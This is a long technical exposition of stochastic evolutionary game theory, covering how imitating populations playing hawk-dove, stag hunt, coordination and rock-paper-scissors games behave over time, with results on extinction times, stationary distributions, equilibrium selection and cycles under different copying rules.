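Near a stable state, the average motion corrects errors rather than letting them build up as they do near a threshold. If luck raises the share of hawks from 0.5 to 0.6, the average motion soon brings it most of the way back. A population can leave only if a run of luck carries it all the way out before the average motion pulls it back. Benaïm and Weibull prove that the probability of this in any one unit of time is at most a constant times e^(−γN), where N is the population size and γ is a positive number that depends on the game, the copying rule and the distance that counts as leaving. The expected time before the population leaves therefore grows at least exponentially with N.

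A population with even a tiny constant chance of leaving the area around a stable state will eventually leave. If the chance is one in a million per unit of time, 99.9 per cent of such populations are still near the stable state after 1,000 units, about 37 per cent after a million, and almost none after ten million. A population can leave after such a long stay without any change in the game or the agents. Benaïm and Weibull call this *metastability*, and note that in large populations the wait may be so long that the eventual departure has little practical importance.

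Even a small population can stay near a mixture of strategies for a long time. *Analysis of these models* follows 30 agents who play hawk-dove under imitate-if-better, with 28 hawks at the start and almost no experimentation. The population reaches an even mixture after about 390 revisions and stays near it until roughly ten million revisions, or more than 300,000 per agent.

Zino and colleagues prove a similar result for games with any number of strategies, provided that the game has a *potential*, a function of the population state that rises when agents move from a worse strategy to a better one. In hawk-dove, where h is the share of hawks, h − h² is a potential. It peaks at h = 1/2, and its slope, 1 − 2h, is the hawks' payoff minus the doves'.

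In their model, agents compare expected payoffs and may copy someone who is doing worse, but a switch from a worse strategy to a better one is always more likely than the reverse. Away from the rest points, steps that raise the potential are therefore more likely than steps that lower it, by at least a fixed factor. For the potential to fall by a given amount, downward steps must outnumber upward ones by a margin proportional to the number of agents. The probability of this falls exponentially as the population grows.

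Zino and colleagues conclude that a large population almost certainly takes an exponentially long time to become uniform, and spends nearly all of that time close to an evolutionarily stable state. They assume that no uniform population is evolutionarily stable. This excludes the coordination game, where the stable states are also absorbing, so a population that reaches one stays there. This is why B can take over a population of 100 agents within 500 revisions, while 30 hawks and doves can coexist for millions of revisions.

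Zino and colleagues' proof covers only populations in which anyone may copy anyone else. For sparser networks, they rely on simulations of their two-option example. One used a random network of 5,000 agents with about 100 neighbours each, and another used a square grid of 5,041 agents. Both populations behaved much like the fully mixed one, moving to the stable state at 3/4 and staying there. But the network determined only whom agents could copy, while their payoffs still depended on what the whole population was doing. The simulations are therefore weak evidence about people who both play with and copy their neighbours. Among such people, a cluster of stag hunters could do well even if most of the population hunts hares.

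### What a limited record can show

Records of real populations cover a limited time, and often only one population. The threshold is below 0.4, but 36 per cent of populations of 100 that start with 40 B players still end at all-A. An observer who saw one of these populations end at all-A might wrongly conclude that the threshold is above 0.4. To locate the threshold, she would need to see many populations, or one much larger population, start from similar shares.

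A long period with little change is also ambiguous. If a million agents began at the threshold of the coordination game, the population would look as steady for the first few units of time as one at a stable equilibrium. An observer can tell the two apart by checking whether small deviations fade, as they do around a stable mixture, or grow, as they do around a threshold.

Even if deviations do fade, the record gives little information about how long the population will stay near a mixture. If it has stayed there for 1,000 units of time, its chance of leaving is probably below 0.3 per cent per unit, because with a higher chance it would have left by now with a probability of at least 95 per cent. But the record is too short to show whether the population leaves once in 10,000 units on average or once in ten billion.

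## The long run with two strategies: extinction, experimentation and the stationary distribution

### Why copying ends in uniformity

If agents copy realised outcomes and never experiment, the population eventually becomes uniform, because a run of luck can take it from any mixed state to a uniform one. This can take a long time: a population of thirty hawks and doves who follow imitate-if-better can stay near an even mixture for millions of revisions.

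While at least one hawk and one dove remain, a dove may become the learner and draw a hawk who has just met a dove. That hawk earned 2, more than any dove can earn, so the learner becomes a hawk. With N agents, at most N − 1 such switches in a row make everyone a hawk. This run is improbable, but its probability from any mixed state is at least some positive number p. The probability that the population is still mixed is therefore at most 1 − p after N − 1 revisions, at most (1 − p)² after 2(N − 1) revisions, and so on towards zero.

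The other two games work similarly. In the stag hunt, a stag hunter who meets a hare hunter earns nothing and may then copy a hare hunter, so a series of chance events can always lead to everyone hunting hare. In the coordination game, B can spread to everyone once two players use it, and a lone B player can always switch back to A.

In hawk-dove, the population ends as all hawks, each earning −1 on average. Hawks can't die out because the last hawk always meets a dove and earns 2, so she never sees anyone doing better to copy. Under the Fermi rule, which sometimes leads a learner to copy a worse performer, either strategy can disappear.

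None of this applies if agents compare expected payoffs. Among 100 agents, copying stops at 51 hawks, so that mixture is an absorbing state. With 101 agents, no mixture gives hawks and doves equal expected payoffs. Hawks have a slightly higher expected payoff than doves when there are 51 hawks and a slightly lower one when there are 52, so the population alternates between the two counts forever.

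### The probability of each ending

When a game can end in two ways, the probability of each follows from the chances of a single step. Let φ(k) be the probability that a strategy eventually takes over when k agents use it. After one revision the count is k + 1, k − 1 or still k, so φ(k) must equal the average of φ over these three possibilities:

φ(k) = up(k) × φ(k + 1) + down(k) × φ(k − 1) + (1 − up(k) − down(k)) × φ(k)

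Rearranging gives

φ(k + 1) − φ(k) = γₖ × (φ(k) − φ(k − 1)), where γₖ = down(k)/up(k)

Each additional user therefore raises the chance of a takeover by γₖ times as much as the previous one did. Since φ(0) = 0 and φ(N) = 1, all these increases must add up to 1. Traulsen and Hauert obtain

φ(k) = (1 + γ₁ + γ₁γ₂ + … + γ₁γ₂⋯γₖ₋₁) / (1 + γ₁ + γ₁γ₂ + … + γ₁γ₂⋯γ_N₋₁)

If steps up and down are equally likely everywhere, every γ is 1 and the formula gives k/N. *Deterministic evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations* (2009) notes that this result holds for any copying rule, provided that only one agent changes at a time.

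The formula must be adjusted for rules under which nobody copies a worse performer. A lone B player in the coordination game always earns 0, so up(1) is 0 and computing γ₁ would mean dividing by zero. In that case φ(1) is also 0, and the sums start one step later. The table gives the results for ten agents who compare realised outcomes.

| B players at the start | Imitate-if-better: chance that B takes over | Proportional imitation: chance that B takes over |
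|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 4% |
| 3 | 15% | 25% |
| 4 | 44% | 61% |
| 5 | 77% | 88% |
| 6 | 95% | 98% |

In the stag hunt under imitate-if-better, the probability that k stag hunters among N agents convert everyone is exactly the probability that N − 2 tosses of a fair coin give at most k − 2 heads. Under proportional imitation, the same holds for a coin that lands heads three quarters of the time. The two probabilities of heads, 1/2 and 3/4, are the thresholds from the average motion. If 60 of 100 agents start out hunting stag, the probability that everyone ends up hunting stag is 97 per cent under imitate-if-better and less than 0.1 per cent under proportional imitation.

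### How long hawks and doves coexist

The replicator dynamic keeps both hawks and doves forever. To find how long a finite population does, compare the time it spends in neighbouring states before the doves die out. Over a long stay near the mixture, the number of hawks must rise from k − 1 to k about as often as it falls from k to k − 1. The time spent at k, relative to the time spent at k − 1, is therefore up(k − 1)/down(k). Under imitate-if-better this ratio is

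(N − k + 1)² / (k(N − k))

which is close to (N − k + 1)/k unless only a few doves are left. That is also the ratio between the probabilities of k heads and k − 1 heads in N tosses of a fair coin, so losing the doves corresponds to N heads in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 2^N. Adding up the exact expected times for every step gives an average wait of about 2 × 2^N revisions in a large population.

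| Agents | Average number of revisions until the doves die out |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2,500 |
| 20 | 2.2 million |
| 30 | 2.2 billion |
| 100 | 2.6 × 10³⁰ |

Under proportional imitation, the wait before a strategy dies out grows by a factor of about 1.69 with each added agent, instead of 2. These agents follow the replicator dynamic on average, but they lose a strategy sooner because the number using each strategy fluctuates more around the mixture.

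*When the mean is not enough* (2015) shows that the time until a strategy dies out can vary so widely that its average is a poor guide. In hawk-dove, the chance of losing the doves at each revision stays almost constant, as with radioactive decay. Among populations of 30, about 1 per cent have lost their doves after 22 million revisions and half after 1.5 billion, while 5 per cent still have both strategies after 6.7 billion.

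### The stationary distribution

Now let agents experiment with probability μ at each revision. The balance between neighbouring states then holds exactly over an unlimited horizon:

time at k − 1 × up(k − 1) = time at k × down(k)

Applying this repeatedly gives the stationary distribution:

time at k / time at 0 = (up(0) × up(1) × … × up(k − 1)) / (down(1) × down(2) × … × down(k))

In a large population, this long product has a simple approximation, which Sandholm (2012), in *Stochastic Imitative Game Dynamics with Committed Agents*, uses to compare equilibria. Let x be the share using one of the strategies. Let r₀₁(x) be the probability that a learner who doesn't use it copies a role model who does, and r₁₀(x) the probability of copying in the other direction. A step up requires a non-user to draw a user, and a step down requires a user to draw a non-user. The chances of these two draws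 are the same, so they cancel, leaving a product of ratios r₀₁/r₁₀. The logarithm of a product is a sum, and with many agents the sum becomes N times an integral:

J(x) = ∫₀ˣ ln(r₀₁(y)/r₁₀(y)) dy

When experimentation is rare, the time spent near x, relative to the time spent near 0, grows roughly like e^(N × J(x)). A population large enough for this approximation to hold spends nearly all its time where J is highest. J rises wherever the average motion is upward and falls wherever it is downward, so in a coordination game J is highest at one of the two ends. Since J(0) is zero, that end is 1 if J(1) is positive and 0 if J(1) is negative.

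| Game | x is the share using | Rule | r₀₁ | r₁₀ | J(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination game | B | Imitate-if-better | x | (1 − x)² | 1 |
| | | Proportional imitation | x(1 + x)/2 | (1 − x)²/2 | 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.39 |
| Stag hunt | Stag | Imitate-if-better | x | 1 − x | 0 |
| | | Proportional imitation | x/4 | 3(1 − x)/4 | −ln 3 ≈ −1.10 |
| Hawk-dove | Hawk | Imitate-if-better | 1 − x | x | 0 |

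Both ln x and ln(1 − x) integrate to −1 between 0 and 1, so the coordination game under imitate-if-better gives −1 + 2 = 1. Proportional imitation adds the integral of ln(1 + x), which is 2 ln 2 − 1. In the stag hunt, the two logarithms cancel under imitate-if-better and leave ln(1/3) under proportional imitation. In hawk-dove, J rises from 0 to ln 2 at an even mixture and falls back to 0. The resulting factor, e^(N ln 2) = 2^N, is the same exponential factor as in the waiting time.

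### When one experimenter is enough

Sandholm assumes that a learner always has at least some fixed positive probability of copying whomever she draws. Neither imitate-if-better nor proportional imitation satisfies this, because under both rules a learner never copies someone who did worse. The product formula doesn't need this assumption, so we can use it to check whether J still gives the right answer when the assumption fails.

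In the coordination game it does. Nobody copies a lone player of either strategy, so leaving either uniform state takes two experimenters. As experimentation vanishes, these requirements cancel, and under imitate-if-better the ratio of time at all-B to time at all-A approaches

(N − 1)^(N − 2) / (N − 1)!

For ten agents the ratio is about 119 under imitate-if-better and 4,862 under proportional imitation. Each further agent multiplies the ratio by a factor that approaches e under imitate-if-better and 4 under proportional imitation, as the values of J(1) imply. J gives only this rate of growth. Using e^(N × J(1)) as the ratio itself would give about 22,000 for ten agents under imitate-if-better.

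In the stag hunt the requirements do not cancel. A lone stag hunter catches nothing and nobody copies her, so undoing all-hare takes two experimenters. A lone hare hunter earns 3, while the stag hunter she met earned nothing. If that stag hunter then revises and draws the hare hunter as her role model, she switches, so a single experimenter can undo all-stag. J(1) is zero under imitate-if-better, which suggests a tie, but the product formula breaks it. When μ is very small,

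time at all-stag / time at all-hare ≈ (N − 1)μ/2

With 100 agents and one experiment in 100,000 revisions, the population is all-hare about 2,000 times as often as it is all-stag. As experimentation vanishes, the population spends all its time hunting hares. Hare hunting also predominates if the population becomes large before experimentation vanishes, but by a smaller margin. At an experimentation rate of 1 per cent, the ratio of hare to stag approaches about 14 to 1 as the population grows.

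The missing minimum can even produce a misleading answer. Suppose a stag is worth 100 and agents use proportional imitation. Then J(1) is ln(97/3), or about 3.5, which strongly favours stag. Yet for any fixed population, vanishing experimentation selects hare, because it takes two experimenters to leave all-hare but only one to leave all-stag. With ten agents, hare becomes the more common state only when μ falls below about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵. At any plausible rate of experimentation, people would nearly always hunt stag.

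### Two limits in either order

To get a clear prediction, theorists usually let the rate of experimentation go to zero and the population size go to infinity. Binmore and Samuelson show that in a game like hawk-dove, the order of these two limits can reverse the prediction.

In the hawk-dove game, an all-hawk population waits about 2/μ revisions for someone to try dove. In a large population, hawks who have just fought will almost always copy that dove before she switches back, and the population returns to the mixture. It then stays near the mixture for about 2 × 2^N revisions. The ratio of time at all-hawk to time near the mixture is therefore about

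1 / (μ × 2^N)

If μ goes to zero first, this ratio grows without limit and the population is almost always all hawks, even though all-hawk is not a Nash equilibrium. If N goes to infinity first, the ratio goes to zero and the population is almost always close to half hawks. When both are fixed, the outcome depends on whether μ is larger or smaller than 1/2^N.

*Analysis of these models* contains a numerical example in which one revision in 10¹⁰ is an experiment. The ratio is about 9 for a population of 30, which therefore spends just over 90 per cent of its time at all-hawk. With 50 agents and the same rate of experimentation, the ratio falls to about 1 to 100,000, and the population is almost always mixed. A population of 100 would be mostly at all-hawk only if fewer than one revision in 10³⁰ were an experiment.

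The critical rate can be much higher under other copying rules. In his survey *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, Sandholm calculates an example with 100 agents whose chance of copying depends only on the role model's payoff. They play a game whose equilibrium has two thirds of them using one strategy. All 100 use that strategy 4.6 per cent of the time when his experimentation parameter is 10⁻⁵, and 83 per cent of the time when it is 10⁻⁷.

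Binmore and Samuelson prefer to let the population grow first, because in the other order a population can get stuck after one strategy dies out by chance. Sandholm agrees for economic settings, where people often make mistakes or experiment, but considers the choice less clear in biology, where mutations can be extremely rare.

The disagreement disappears if hawks and doves compare expected payoffs and never copy a worse performer. A single dove in an all-hawk population then does better than the hawks, and copying returns the population to the mixture. Going from 51 hawks to 100 would take 49 experimenters, because copying only pushes the population back. All-hawk therefore becomes rarer as μ falls, and the mixture is selected in either order. Binmore and Samuelson's agents also judge strategies by their average payoffs, but a random shock to an agent's payoff can make her abandon the better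 strategy. A run of such errors can eliminate a strategy without any experimentation, so the order matters again.

Sandholm's survey proves that the order is also irrelevant in two-strategy games if agents usually choose the best reply to what others are doing and occasionally make mistakes. Such agents can choose a strategy that nobody else uses, so a strategy that has died out can always return.

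### Agents who never switch

People who care little about a game, or have too much else to think about, may never reconsider their strategy. Sandholm (2012) adds such *committed agents* to a population of imitators. If at least one agent is committed to each strategy, neither strategy can die out, and the process has a unique stationary distribution even without experimentation.

He proves that with his minimum copying probability and a fixed number of committed agents, the order of limits no longer matters in games with two strategies. The stationary distribution of a large population depends on J whichever limit is taken first, and also when there is no experimentation. The most common states are always near Nash equilibria. Without committed agents, an all-hawk population stays that way until an agent experiments, and the expected wait grows without bound as μ goes to zero. If one agent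 is committed to dove, the others can always copy it, so the wait stays short.

Committed agents have a large effect even in a small group. With 30 agents under imitate-if-better, one committed to hawk and one to dove, and no experimentation, the product formula gives the share of time in which the committed dove is the only dove as 29/(2²⁹ − 1), or about 1 in 18 million. Without committed agents, the same population spent nine tenths of its time at all-hawk when experiments were rare enough.

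One committed agent per strategy is not always enough when nobody copies a worse performer. In the coordination game, a single committed B player never attracts a follower, but two sometimes meet, earn 2 and attract others. Committed agents can also break a tie. In a stag hunt with 100 agents, two committed stag hunters and one committed hare hunter, the state with the most possible stag hunters is 98 times as common under imitate-if-better as the state with the fewest. Vanishing experimentation favoured hare in the same game.

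Sandholm also considers committed agents who make up a fixed fraction of the population instead of a fixed number. These agents shift the whole distribution towards their own mix of strategies. If they are numerous and most of them use the same strategy, nearly everyone else ends up using it too.

### Risk dominance or payoff dominance

A state is *stochastically stable* if the process still spends a positive share of its time there as experimentation vanishes. *Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching of Players* traces the concept to Foster and Young in 1990. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) still uses it as the standard criterion, and finds the stable state by comparing how hard it is to leave each equilibrium. The best-known results differ because they assume agents leave equilibria in different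 ways.

Kandori, Mailath and Rob's agents choose the best reply to the current population, apart from rare experiments. Hunting stag is the best reply only when more than about three quarters of the others hunt stag. In a population of 100, it therefore takes about 25 simultaneous experimenters to move the population from all-stag to all-hare, and about 75 to move it back. When experiments are rare, 25 at once are far more likely than 75, so the population spends nearly all its time at all-hare, the risk-dominant equilibrium. H. Peyton Young reached the same conclusion in 1993 for games of this kind, with agents who respond to a sample of recent play.

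Robson and Vega-Redondo (1996), in *Efficient Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching*, found instead that the payoff-dominant equilibrium is selected, whether or not it is also risk-dominant. In their model, agents meet in random pairs and move towards the strategy with the higher average realised payoff. If two people in an all-hare population try hunting stag and happen to meet, stag averages 4 that round and everyone else has a reason to switch. In an all-stag population of 100, at least 21 agents must switch to hare to bring the stag hunters' average below 3, even if every hare hunter meets a stag hunter. According to *Random matching in adaptive dynamics*, the result still holds if agents meet any fixed number of partners before they adjust, so even a little luck in matching can overturn Kandori, Mailath and Rob's result.

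Imitate-if-better also relies on realised outcomes, but it selects hare because a learner compares her payoff with one other person's rather than comparing the two strategies' averages. A stag hunter who earned nothing switches when she sees a single hare hunter, even though nearly all the other stag hunters earned 4.

| How agents revise in the stag hunt | Experimenters needed to undo all-hare | Experimenters needed to undo all-stag | Selected |
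|---|---|---|---|
| Best reply to the current population | about 75 | about 25 | Hare |
| Strategy with the higher realised average | 2 | 21 | Stag |
| Imitate-if-better, one role model | 2 | 1 | Hare |

The first two rows are for 100 agents, while the third holds for a population of any size above a handful.

In Binmore and Samuelson's model, learning itself is noisy, so counting experimenters is not enough to determine the long-run outcome. A revising agent abandons her strategy if her average payoff plus a random shock falls below a fixed aspiration level, and then usually copies someone at random. One experimenter is enough to move the population out of either uniform state, and a series of mistaken switches can then carry it across the threshold. Their criterion is J with abandonment probabilities in place of copying probabilities.

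In one of their examples, agents abandon strategy X with probability 0 when everyone else plays X and 0.75 when everyone else plays Y. They abandon Y with probability 0.5 when everyone else plays Y and 0.25 when everyone else plays X. The threshold is 1/2, so neither strategy is risk-dominant. But a population near all-X rarely takes a step away from it, while at all-Y half of those who revise give up their strategy. The ratio of time at all-X to time at all-Y therefore grows like (4/3)^N. X, which has the higher payoff when everyone plays it, is still selected if a small change in payoffs makes Y risk-dominant.

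The depth of a barrier therefore matters as well as its width. This is also true of best-reply models in which agents make a mistake less often when it would lose them more payoff. Sandholm's survey compares these mistakes with equally likely ones in a variant of the stag hunt, where hunting hare pays 2 and hunting stag pays 7 times the square of the share hunting stag. Stag pays more once that share exceeds about 0.53, so hare is slightly risk-dominant. When 100 agents make all mistakes equally often, with 10 per cent of choices made at random, nearly all the time at least 88 of them are hunting hare. When they rarely make mistakes that lose a lot of payoff, all 100 nearly always hunt stag, because stag's payoff lead above the threshold is much larger than hare's lead below it. If payoffs change in proportion to the share hunting stag, as in the ordinary stag hunt, both kinds of mistake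 select the risk-dominant equilibrium.

Binmore and Samuelson's model also selects the risk-dominant equilibrium under some conditions, such as when agents mostly abandon strategies for reasons unrelated to the game, or when they almost always recognise the better reply. The payoff-dominant equilibrium is most likely to be selected when the risk-dominant strategy earns less against itself than against the other strategy. Binmore and Samuelson cite experiments by Straub in which the risk-dominant equilibrium was the most common outcome in seven of eight games. The exception was the only game with this payoff feature, which fits their prediction but is only one case.

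The average motion is also not enough to predict which equilibrium is selected. Suppose a stag is worth 6, so that the threshold under the replicator dynamic is 1/2. The table compares three copying rules with the same average motion, x(1 − x)(x − 1/2).

| Probability of copying | r₀₁ | r₁₀ | J(1) | Selected by J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role model's payoff divided by 6 | x | 1/2 | ln 2 − 1 ≈ −0.31 | Hare |
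| Gap between own payoff and 6, divided by 6 | 1/2 | 1 − x | 1 − ln 2 ≈ 0.31 | Stag |
| Proportional imitation | x/2 | (1 − x)/2 | 0 | Tie |

The average motion depends on the difference between r₀₁ and r₁₀, while J depends on their ratio. Learners who look only at their own payoff rarely leave all-stag, because nearly everyone there earned the maximum, whereas those who look only at the role model's payoff rarely leave all-hare, because the few stag hunters there earned almost nothing. Sandholm finds the same contrast between these two rules in simple coordination games. Two large populations, each using a different one of these rules, would look alike over any intermediate period but spend the long run at different equilibria.

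### Is the long run too long?

The main objection to all these results is that the long run they describe may be too far off to matter. In Kandori, Mailath and Rob's model, many agents must experiment at the same time, which can take longer than any relevant horizon. Binmore and Samuelson give an example with 100 agents, an experimentation rate of 1 in 1,000, and 33 experimenters needed to reach the risk-dominant equilibrium. If every agent revises once per period, the expected wait is about 1.7 × 10⁷² periods.

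They reply that the wait is far shorter when learning is noisy. In their model, with the same figures, it is about 300,000 periods, because one experimenter is enough to start the process and ordinary mistakes then complete it. Halving the experimentation rate roughly doubles this wait when experiments are rare, but multiplies the wait in the best-reply model by 2³³, or more than eight billion. Robson and Vega-Redondo also find relatively fast convergence in their model, where two experimenters who happen to meet can be enough to move the population to the better equilibrium.

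Glenn Ellison gives a different reply, which Binmore and Samuelson describe. If people play only with their two nearest neighbours, a few experimenters can convert the people beside them, who then convert their own neighbours. The wait then depends on the experimentation rate much as it does under noisy learning. This reply requires a suitable local structure, so it does not apply to populations in which everyone meets everyone else.

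Even with noisy learning, a population can take a very long time to reach the better standard. In the coordination game under imitate-if-better, ten agents who experiment once in 1,000 revisions need about 19 million revisions on average, or nearly two million per agent, to get from all-A to all-B, even though B is better and the population is tiny. Two B players must appear at about the same time, and 98 per cent of such pairs then fail to win over the rest. When experimentation is rare and the population large, each further agent multiplies the wait by about 1.8, because more agents must adopt B by chance before the population crosses the threshold.

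Almost all of this time passes before the successful takeover begins. *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations* calculates how long a takeover lasts when it starts from a single newcomer. In that model, successful takeovers by strategy A and by strategy B take the same average time, even if one is far less likely than the other, so an unlikely change of equilibrium need not be slow once it starts.

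## Three or more strategies: cycles, dominated strategies and rare experimentation

### Rock-paper-scissors

With two strategies, the average motion can only carry a strategy's share up or down. With three, a population can also go round in circles. In rock-paper-scissors, a player earns 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. Let r, p and s be the shares playing rock, paper and scissors. Rock then has an expected payoff of s − p, and the average payoff is always zero because one player's win is another's loss. The replicator dynamic is therefore

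rate of change of r = r(s − p)

rate of change of p = p(r − s)

rate of change of s = s(p − r)

The three proportional growth rates add up to zero, so the product r × p × s never changes. The population moves along a closed curve around the even mixture. Paper spreads when rock is common, then scissors spreads, then rock again. If the population starts with 50 per cent rock and 25 per cent each of the others, every share swings between 19 and 50 per cent forever. Small circuits take about 11 units of time. Rock's share ends each circuit where it began, so scissors and paper have the same average share over the circuit. The same reasoning applies to the other pairs, so each strategy averages one third.

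Chance has a much larger effect here than in hawk-dove because nothing pulls the population back to its old curve after a disturbance. Suppose N agents revise one at a time, and each learner plays one game against her role model and adopts the role model's strategy if she loses. The average motion is then exactly the replicator dynamic above. Let R, P and S be the numbers of rock, paper and scissors players. A switch from rock to paper changes the product R × P × S by S × (R − P − 1). Weighting the three possible switches by their probabilities cancels everything except the −1 terms, so the expected product falls by a fraction 3/(N(N − 1)) with each revision.

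For 100 agents, the expected product halves about every 23 units of time. The chance that all three strategies are still in use after 350 units is below 1 per cent, whereas 100 hawks and doves would coexist for about 10²⁸ units on average. Once rock disappears, scissors beat paper every time and take over.

### When everyone revises at once

Even an infinite population can drift towards the edge if it changes in steps. Suppose each share is multiplied once per period by 1 + δ × (payoff − average), where δ is the length of the period. In rock-paper-scissors, the three multipliers average 1, so their product is less than 1 unless all three are equal. The product of the shares therefore falls every period, and the population spirals outward. With δ = 0.1, a small deviation from equal shares doubles about every 42 units of time, or roughly four circuits. Halving δ doubles this time, but the population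 still spirals outward.

Discrete models that become the replicator dynamic as δ shrinks can also differ from one another. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos's *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics* compares three of them in congestion games with two choices, such as two roads that each get slower as more people use them.

| Model | New share of strategy i | Behaviour as δ grows |
|---|---|---|
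| Reproduction | xᵢ(1 + δFᵢ)/(1 + δ × average payoff) | Always converges |
| Proportional imitation | xᵢ + δxᵢ(Fᵢ − average payoff) | Convergent, unstable or chaotic, depending on the equilibrium |
| Exponential weights | Proportional to xᵢ × e^(δFᵢ) | Unstable above some δ, and nearly always chaotic |

The third model comes from machine learning, where a program gives more weight to options with higher total payoffs so far. "Chaotic" here means that there is an uncountable set of starting points such that the paths from any two of them come arbitrarily close together and move apart again, infinitely often.

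Hawk-dove has the same structure as these congestion games, since hawks lose their advantage as they become more common. Under proportional imitation, the new share of hawks is h + δh(1 − h)(1 − 2h). The even mixture is stable if δ is below 4. At δ = 5, the population overshoots the even mixture each period and settles into a cycle, alternating between 28 and 72 per cent hawks. The reproduction model avoids this cycle because a longer period also increases the number it divides by.

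These effects occur only with large steps. If each agent compares expected payoffs with one role model per period, then δ times the payoff difference is a copying probability and cannot exceed 1. This bound limits δ to 1 in hawk-dove and guarantees convergence in any two-strategy game with random pairing. A δ of 5 would mean that agents revise several times using the same outdated payoffs. With three strategies, limiting δ does not guarantee convergence, because play in rock-paper-scissors spirals outward at every step size.

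### Contexts as voters

Cycles can arise even when nobody's payoff depends on what others do. In Urbano Arellano and Wang's model, each agent applies one general option to whatever context she faces and compares herself only with someone in the same context. Suppose there are three options and three contexts.

| Context | How often it occurs | Best option | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
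| 2 | 1/4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 5/12 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Option 1 does better than option 2 in contexts 1 and 3, which together occur 75 per cent of the time. Under imitate-if-better, its margin over option 2 is therefore 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The calculation is the same as for an election in which each context is a voter with votes in proportion to its frequency. An option's share grows at a rate equal to its average margin over the options currently in use. Under other copying rules, only part of a context's frequency counts towards the margin, depending on how likely agents are to copy when they see a better result there.

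A *Condorcet winner* is an option with a positive margin over every other. Urbano Arellano and Wang prove that the population converges on one option from every mixed start if and only if that option is a Condorcet winner. Its smallest margin determines the speed of convergence. If context 1 occurred 60 per cent of the time, option 1 would be the Condorcet winner with a smallest margin of 0.2, and the share using any other option would eventually fall by 20 per cent per period.

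With the frequencies in the table, option 1 beats option 2, option 2 beats option 3 and option 3 beats option 1, so there is no Condorcet winner. Urbano Arellano and Wang let agents copy a better performer with probability 0.24, which reduces the margins to 0.12, 0.04 and 0.08. When all three options are in use, their shares stay constant only at 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. At those shares, for example, option 1 gains 0.12 × 1/3 = 0.04 from option 2 and loses 0.08 × 1/2 = 0.04 to option 3.

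From any other mixed start, the population spirals outward, as in rock-paper-scissors. Near the constant state, a circuit takes about 157 periods. Later, nearly everyone uses option 1 for a long time, then option 3, then option 2, then option 1 again. While nearly everyone uses option 1, option 3 grows by 8 per cent per period from a tiny share, and option 2 shrinks by 12 per cent. The longer this lasts, the rarer option 2 becomes and the longer it later takes to recover. Eventually, each circuit takes about 27 per cent longer than the one before.

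Every strategy's share therefore comes arbitrarily close to 0 and to 1 again and again. An observer could easily mistake one of the long stays near a single strategy for a lasting consensus. The time-averaged shares never converge either, because the latest stay always makes up a sizeable part of the elapsed time. Under the continuous replicator dynamic with the same margins, the population would follow a closed curve and the averages would converge.

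The result for larger sets of options uses the idea of a *maximal lottery*. A lottery picks an option at random with fixed probabilities, and it is maximal if its pick has an average margin of at least zero against every option. The *essential set* contains every option that has a positive probability in some maximal lottery. In the example, the only maximal lottery has probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, so the essential set contains all three options. It would not contain a fourth option that lost to all three.

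Urbano Arellano and Wang prove that the population fails to converge from almost every starting point if and only if the essential set contains a cycle. If no two options tie, there is either a Condorcet winner, in which case the population always reaches a consensus, or such a cycle, in which case it almost never settles.

Small changes in whom people observe can decide which of these happens. Suppose the three contexts occur 45, 30 and 25 per cent of the time. Context 1 occurs less than half the time, so the options cycle. But if people sample from the whole population and ignore anyone in a different context, those in rare contexts seldom find anyone to compare themselves with. Each context is then weighted by its frequency squared: 0.2025, 0.09 and 0.0625. Context 1 now outweighs the other two together, and everyone converges on option 1.

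Comparing across contexts can also reverse a result. In another of their examples, one option earns 0, 3 and 4 in three equally common contexts, and a second earns 5, 1 and 2 in the same contexts. The first does better in two of the three, so it takes over if people compare results within the same context. If they compare results regardless of context, the second wins five of the nine possible comparisons and takes over instead.

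Cycles cannot occur if options and contexts can be ordered so that the ranking of any two options changes at most once from the first context to the last. For example, the options might run from cautious to bold and the contexts from bad times to good, with bolder options overtaking more cautious ones as times improve. Under this condition, and barring ties, imitate-if-better leads the population to converge on the best option for the median context.

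Proportional imitation avoids these cycles in every environment. Its margins are proportional to differences in average performance, and if option 1 has a higher average than option 2, and option 2 has a higher average than option 3, then option 1 also has a higher average than option 3. Suppose the three contexts above are equally common and the best, second and worst options in each earn 3, 2 and 1. All three options then average 2, so their shares stay constant under proportional imitation. If option 1 earned 4 instead of 3 in its best context, all proportional imitators would converge on it. Imitate-if-better would produce cycles in both cases.

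Urbano Arellano and Wang prove that, with at least three contexts, proportional imitation is the only rule that guarantees convergence in every environment, among rules that never copy an equal or worse performer. The rule may first rescale performance, differently in each context. The probability of copying across a large gap must equal the sum of the probabilities for the smaller gaps that make it up. Imitate-if-better fails this condition because it copies a better performer with the same probability whatever the size of the gap.

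The theorem assumes that an option's performance in a context does not depend on how many people use it. This assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors, so proportional imitators can cycle there too.

### Do dominated strategies always die out?

Under the replicator dynamic, a strategy that always earns less than another disappears. In Urbano Arellano and Wang's basic model, an option that does worse than another against every option also disappears, even while the rest keep cycling. *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* (Mertikopoulos and Viossat, 2022) shows that these results depend on an assumption about whom people meet.

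In the standard models, a learner meets one person at random, so her chance of considering a strategy equals its share of the population. Mertikopoulos and Viossat let learners sometimes meet several people before deciding. Suppose a learner who meets someone with her own strategy then meets a second person at random. If x is the share of strategy 1, a user of strategy 2 considers strategy 1 with probability x(2 − x), while a user of strategy 1 considers strategy 2 with probability (1 − x)(1 + x). Users of the more common strategy meet each other more often, so they more often get a second chance to consider the other strategy.

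Suppose strategy 1 always pays 10, strategy 2 always pays 9, and people copy with a probability proportional to the role model's payoff. With a single draw, strategy 2 dies out. With the second draw, the flows balance when

(2 − x) × 10 = (1 + x) × 9

The solution is x = 0.58, so 42 per cent of the population still plays the dominated strategy. That strategy would die out only if its payoff were 5 or less.

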